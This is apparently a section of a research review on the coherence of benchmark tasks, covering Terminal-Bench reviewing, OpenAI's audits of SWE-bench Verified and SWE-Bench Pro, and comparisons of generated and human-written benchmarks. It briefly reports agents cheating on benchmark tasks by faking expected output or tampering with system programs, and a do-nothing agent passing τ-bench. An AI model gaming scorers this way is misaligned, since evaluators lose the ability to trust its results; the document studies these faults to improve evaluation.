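Terminal-Bench is a good place to look for safeguards against these mistakes because its contributors submit a prompt, environment, solution and tests together. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026) describes the faults that recur in these submissions, based on more than a year of writing and reviewing them. It is one reviewer's account with few counts, so it is better evidence of which mistakes people make than of how often they make them.

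An author who knows the purpose of a task also knows the answer, which can cause a mismatch. Bercovich gives the example of an invoice task whose solution corrects misspellings using Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one word into another. The task's author also invented the misspellings, and could just as easily have invented some that this method misses. An agent that cleans the data in a different but reasonable way may fail.

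To find such assumptions, Bercovich checks where the facts in the reference solution come from. A fair solution runs commands that reveal the problem before it applies a fix. If it applies the fix without running them, the author may have used knowledge that an agent could not obtain.

Authors also test for things they never requested, such as whether Pandas, a data-analysis library, is installed. In a task about file permissions, one set of tests checked whether the right people could perform the right operations. Another inspected the permission settings directly, so it could reject different settings that have the same effect.

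Bercovich advises authors to run their own tasks and read the records of failed attempts to see whether the agent failed because the task was hard or because it was unfair. Running a task is a good way to notice a missing tool, since a solution that calls a program that isn't installed stops with an error, but it rarely reveals a hidden requirement.

Even an experienced author can miss a mismatch between the prompt and the test. Bercovich submitted install-windows-3.11, whose test Wang and colleagues' auditor found to rely on a connection the prompt never mentioned. An earlier task, install-windows-xp, required an administrator account named tb-admin. Its test checked for a user picture that exists on the disk only if certain setup scripts have run, so it might have failed an agent that created the account another way. This task was left out of the benchmark because it took too long to run.

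Review catches only some of these faults. Terminal-Bench's maintainers eventually repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 (31%). Bercovich also cites an audit of five terminal benchmarks in which agents could cheat on more than 15% of tasks. Some of the exploits only faked the expected output, which suggests a weak scorer, while others tampered with the system's programs.

These tasks are also not purely human work. Bercovich says the most common problem in submissions is instructions written by a language model. If the contributor wrote the tests for such a task, its prompt and scorer have different authors, so it loses the supposed advantage of a single author.

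### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

In SWE-bench, the prompt is an issue, which is a bug report or a request for a change. The scorer is based on the tests in the pull request, the code change that resolved the issue. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 developers screened 1,699 of these tasks, with three labelling each one. They flagged 38.3% for vague prompts and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks.

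A severe label from any one of the three developers was enough to discard a task, so these figures probably overstate the number of faults. If each developer independently and wrongly flagged a tenth of the sound tasks, this rule would discard 27% of them (1 − 0.9³). The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified came from those that passed the screening.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the remaining tasks still had many faults. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark built from project histories in a similar way.

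| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro, public tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks that engineers reviewed | 138 that OpenAI's o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts | 286 that an automatic filter flagged |
| Engineers per task | At least 6 | 5 |
| Faulty tasks found | About 82 (59.4% of those reviewed) | 249 (87% of those reviewed) |
| Share of the whole benchmark | At least 16% | 34% |

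The 59.4% figure applies only to the reviewed tasks, which were chosen because a strong model failed them and are therefore more likely to be broken than the rest of SWE-bench Verified. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the defect rate for the whole benchmark would be 16%. The tests enforced specific implementation details in 35.5% of the reviewed tasks and checked behaviour that the prompt didn't describe in another 18.8%. A further 5.1% had other faults. The audit could find few false passes, because o3 would probably have solved tasks with lenient tests consistently, which would have kept them out of the review.

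In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI sorted the faults into overly strict tests, prompts that omit requirements, tests that accept incomplete work, and prompts that point towards the wrong behaviour. In a parallel review, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

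The engineers considered lenient tests the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. They examined only flagged tasks, so the audit doesn't count faults in the other 445. Like *BOBA*'s reviewers, they had seen the tests, so they may have overlooked some hidden requirements.

A forum post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reports an audit of the whole set that found 15–24% of tasks unsolvable. Excluding tasks whose main fault was a lenient test lowers the OpenAI engineers' figure to about 25%, close to the top of that range. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (about 66%), although some of the repaired tasks may not have been broken.

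Models can sometimes pass tasks that these reviewers consider broken. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro reached 80.3%, but no model could exceed 75% if a quarter of the tasks were impossible. Some models must therefore have guessed or memorized the missing details.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the prompt didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included the fact that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1, which is direct evidence of memorization. A hidden requirement can thus favour a model trained on the solution over one that has only the prompt.

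### Parts that people wrote for other purposes

Three tasks illustrate how these mismatches arise.

| Project | What the issue describes | What the tests also require |
|---|---|---|
| SymPy (mathematics) | A function misses one solution of an equation | Fixes for two other problems that the same pull request resolved |
| Pylint (code checking) | Diagrams ignore the types declared in the code | A helper function named `get_annotation` |
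| scikit-learn (machine learning) | A function ignores a setting called `copy` | A deprecation warning with exact wording that developers settled on later |

These tasks could become incoherent without anyone making a mistake. The person who reported the SymPy problem described one fault, but the developer fixed three and tested them all. The mismatch appeared when the benchmark's creators turned the report into a prompt and the tests into a scorer. OpenAI similarly explains that contributors write issues and pull requests to collaborate, often over long discussions, and write tests to check one particular change.

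No single person wrote all the parts of these tasks to measure an agent. The faults resemble artifact drift, except that people wrote the separate parts. The audits are therefore strong evidence that we shouldn't assume human-written parts fit together, but weak evidence about how well they fit when one person writes a whole task for a benchmark. OpenAI recommends that experienced developers write tasks specifically to test models.

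A measuring purpose is no guarantee either, as Zhu and colleagues' do-nothing agent showed on τ-bench.

Most benchmarks are hard to classify as human-made or generated because they combine sources. Only about a third of the 445 that Bean and colleagues reviewed relied on a single source. Of the 445, 43.3% included new handcrafted items, 42.6% reused data from other benchmarks, 38.2% drew on exams or other existing sources, and 31.2% included items from language models.

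The review is sometimes relevant to coherence but doesn't measure it, because its 29 reviewers read papers and answered questions about each benchmark's design, and did not compare individual prompts with their scorers. They found that 53.4% of the papers gave evidence of construct validity and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. These practices suggest how carefully researchers justify their benchmarks, but a benchmark whose paper has neither could still contain coherent tasks.

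The reviewers' answers also have some error. Two people reviewed 46 of the papers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On a yes/no question, that would correspond to two reviewers giving the same answer about 76% of the time.

### Direct comparisons of generated and human benchmarks

*AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) compared generated data-analysis tasks with human-made benchmarks in computational biology, materials science and clinical imaging. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol each wrote 50 tasks per field. The same two models rated the tasks from 1 to 5 for verifiability, usefulness and suitability for testing agents. The generated tasks had higher average ratings than the human-made ones in every field.

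Verifiability is the closest of these criteria to coherence. It measures whether the question and files lead to a clear answer that someone can check, and tasks with missing inputs are rated lower. The table shows these ratings alongside the best score among ten models on each benchmark.

| | Human-made | By Opus 4.8 | By GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational biology, verifiability | 2.43 | 3.08 | 4.08 |
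| Computational biology, best score | 98.0% | 81.0% | 96.0% |
| Materials science, verifiability | 4.76 | 3.49 | 3.93 |
| Materials science, best score | 97.7% | 90.0% | 96.0% |

The judges had also written the generated tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 gave GPT-5.6 Sol's tasks higher averages than its own, so it didn't simply favour its own work, but both judges could still favour generated tasks over human ones. Each generator had also checked its drafts for verifiability and revised those that failed, so the final ratings partly repeat a check that the generated tasks had already been through.

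The judges saw the question and the data files but not the stored answer, so their ratings can show that an input is missing, but not whether the scorer accepts the right answer.

The models' scores are more informative about how often the stored answers are wrong. The scorer requires an exact match, so a correct attempt normally fails if the stored answer is wrong. The best model scored 98.0% on the human-made biology tasks, so there were at most 2% on which it never matched the stored answer. The limit is 4% for the biology tasks generated by GPT-5.6 Sol and 19% for those generated by Claude Opus 4.8. The true shares of wrong answers may be much lower, because the researchers selected the generated tasks for difficulty. But a model could also match a wrong answer by making the same mistake as the generator.

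These scores also cast doubt on the judges. The judges gave the human-made biology benchmark only 2.43 for verifiability, yet GPT-6 Astra reached the stored answer on almost every task. Unless it had memorised the answers, the questions and files evidently contained enough information to find them.

In *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2026) present BenchMaker, which writes questions from a short description of what to test. They compared it with three human-made benchmarks, MATH (mathematics), MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) and HellaSwag (common sense). A judging model rated task relevance and label correctness. The researchers corrected the scores for the length of the judge's explanations, then set each human benchmark's score to 1.

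| | Task relevance | Label correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.151 | 0.922 |
| Academic subjects | 1.211 | 1.032 |
| Common sense | 1.084 | 0.987 |

The generated benchmarks' higher task relevance is weak evidence of coherence. For that rating, the judge saw only a question and the name of an ability, and decided whether the question tests that ability, which is a matter of construct validity. The relevant measure is label correctness, or whether the stored answer is right, and the generated benchmarks scored slightly lower on it than the human-written ones in two of the three subjects.

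Yuan and colleagues also checked 80 generated questions by hand. Three had wrong answers and three were confusing, an error rate of 7.5%. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 15%. They did not check the human-written benchmarks in the same way.

Two of the published examples show such faults. One question refers to a diagram that doesn't exist, although a reader can answer it without one. In the other, Lily has organised a charity event, and her brother wins an award without mentioning her. The question asks how she will probably respond. In all four options she congratulates him and says that she feels overlooked, but the scorer accepts only one. Nothing in the story clearly favours that option, so an equally reasonable choice gets no credit.

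*What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) compares human-written reading comprehension questions with ones generated by GPT-4 Turbo. The model wrote new versions of CondaQA, which tests understanding of negation, and DROP, which tests reasoning about quantities in a text. Sixteen language researchers judged whether the generated and original items followed the rules for writing them. They considered 64.5% of the generated CondaQA questions valid, compared with 58.1% of the originals. For DROP, the figures were 81.2% and 78.1%. They examined only 63 passage-question pairs in total, so these gaps are too small to show that either kind is better.

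The generated items were mostly easier for models. GPT-4o's accuracy on CondaQA rose from 69.8% on the original questions to 84.1% on the generated ones, which moved it from last to first among five models.

Gill and colleagues removed invalid items, had people answer the remaining generated questions, and kept those on which at least two of three agreed. The answer key therefore came from people, not the model, so the study tests whether a model can write a clear question of the required kind, but not whether it can write a scorer that fits the question.

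Older studies of short questions also found no consistent human advantage. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), crowdworkers agreed with 90–100% of the labels on generated items, sometimes a higher rate than for comparable human-written items. *Improving model-written evals for AI safety benchmarking* later found quality problems in both the human-written and generated questions from that work. None of these questions needed tools, so neither human nor model writers could make the mistake of leaving out a required tool.

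### Unrelated scorers and flawed scorers

The audits of Terminal-Bench and τ-bench suggest that it is not rare for people to write flawed scorers, though they may rarely write one that is unrelated to the prompt.

One way to tell an unrelated scorer from one that is unfair but related is to take an attempt that does what the prompt asks and passes, then undo only the requested result. If the attempt still passes, the scorer doesn't depend on that result. Suppose an agent in the repaired sales.csv task emails the right figure and also writes "region" in report.txt. Deleting the email leaves the score unchanged, so the original scorer is unrelated to the request. In the SymPy task, a program with all three fixes passes, and removing the fix described in the prompt should make it fail, so this scorer is unfair but related.

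Some evidence supports the narrower claim. Crupi and colleagues found tasks that accept an empty or default function only in CoderEval, which reuses existing projects, and not in HumanEval or MBPP, where people wrote each problem along with its tests. The difference may arise because those people intended their problems to measure something, but the problems are also much shorter and easier to test.

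Other evidence goes against the idea that human authors make fewer of these mistakes. In some τ-bench tasks, the agent should refuse the customer's request, but an agent that does nothing also passes because the scorer doesn't check for the refusal. People had verified the stored end states of those tasks by hand. OpenAI also says that some tests in the original SWE-bench were unrelated to the issue, although different people wrote the issues and the tests.

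Generated tasks also contain unrelated scorers, such as the one by GPT-5.4 that gives every non-empty reply 0.1. But none of these studies checked both human-written and generated tasks of the same type for such scorers, so they don't show whether humans or models write more of them.

### A matched comparison

A fair test would start with a large set of short briefs, each stating what to measure and which tools are available. Researchers would assign the briefs at random to four groups:

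| | One author writes every part | Different authors write the parts |
|---|---|---|
| People | One person | Several people, each seeing only what the others wrote down |
| Models | One model in a single session | Separate calls to the model |

This design separates the effect of being human from the effect of writing all the parts together. If the tasks in the left column were equally coherent, the advantage would come from single authorship, and a generator could have it too. The human authors would have to work without a language model, because many contributors now use one to write the prompt. Another group could combine people and models. Detailed human direction made AutoBenchmark's tasks harder, but nobody measured its effect on coherence.

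All groups would use the same task format and have the same opportunities to test and revise their work. The researchers would count faults before filtering, because published human benchmarks have usually passed a review that raw generated tasks have not. They would also give reviewers the complete scorer in every case, unlike in the ClawEnvKit comparison.

People who haven't seen the scorer would then write correct attempts from the prompt alone. Other testers would take the attempts that pass, undo the requested result, and run them again. If no correct attempt at a task passes, several reviewers who don't know who wrote the task would compare the scorer with the prompt. They would record missing tools and hidden requirements separately, so that they don't count a scorer as unrelated to the prompt when it is only unfair.

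Such a study would need many tasks if unrelated scorers are rare. Each group would need about 420 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 1% and 4% at the 5% significance level. At the 17 hours per task that TheAgentCompany required, writing the tasks for one human group would take more than 7,000 hours. Smaller tasks would take less time to write, but would have fewer places where the prompt, resources and scorer could be inconsistent.
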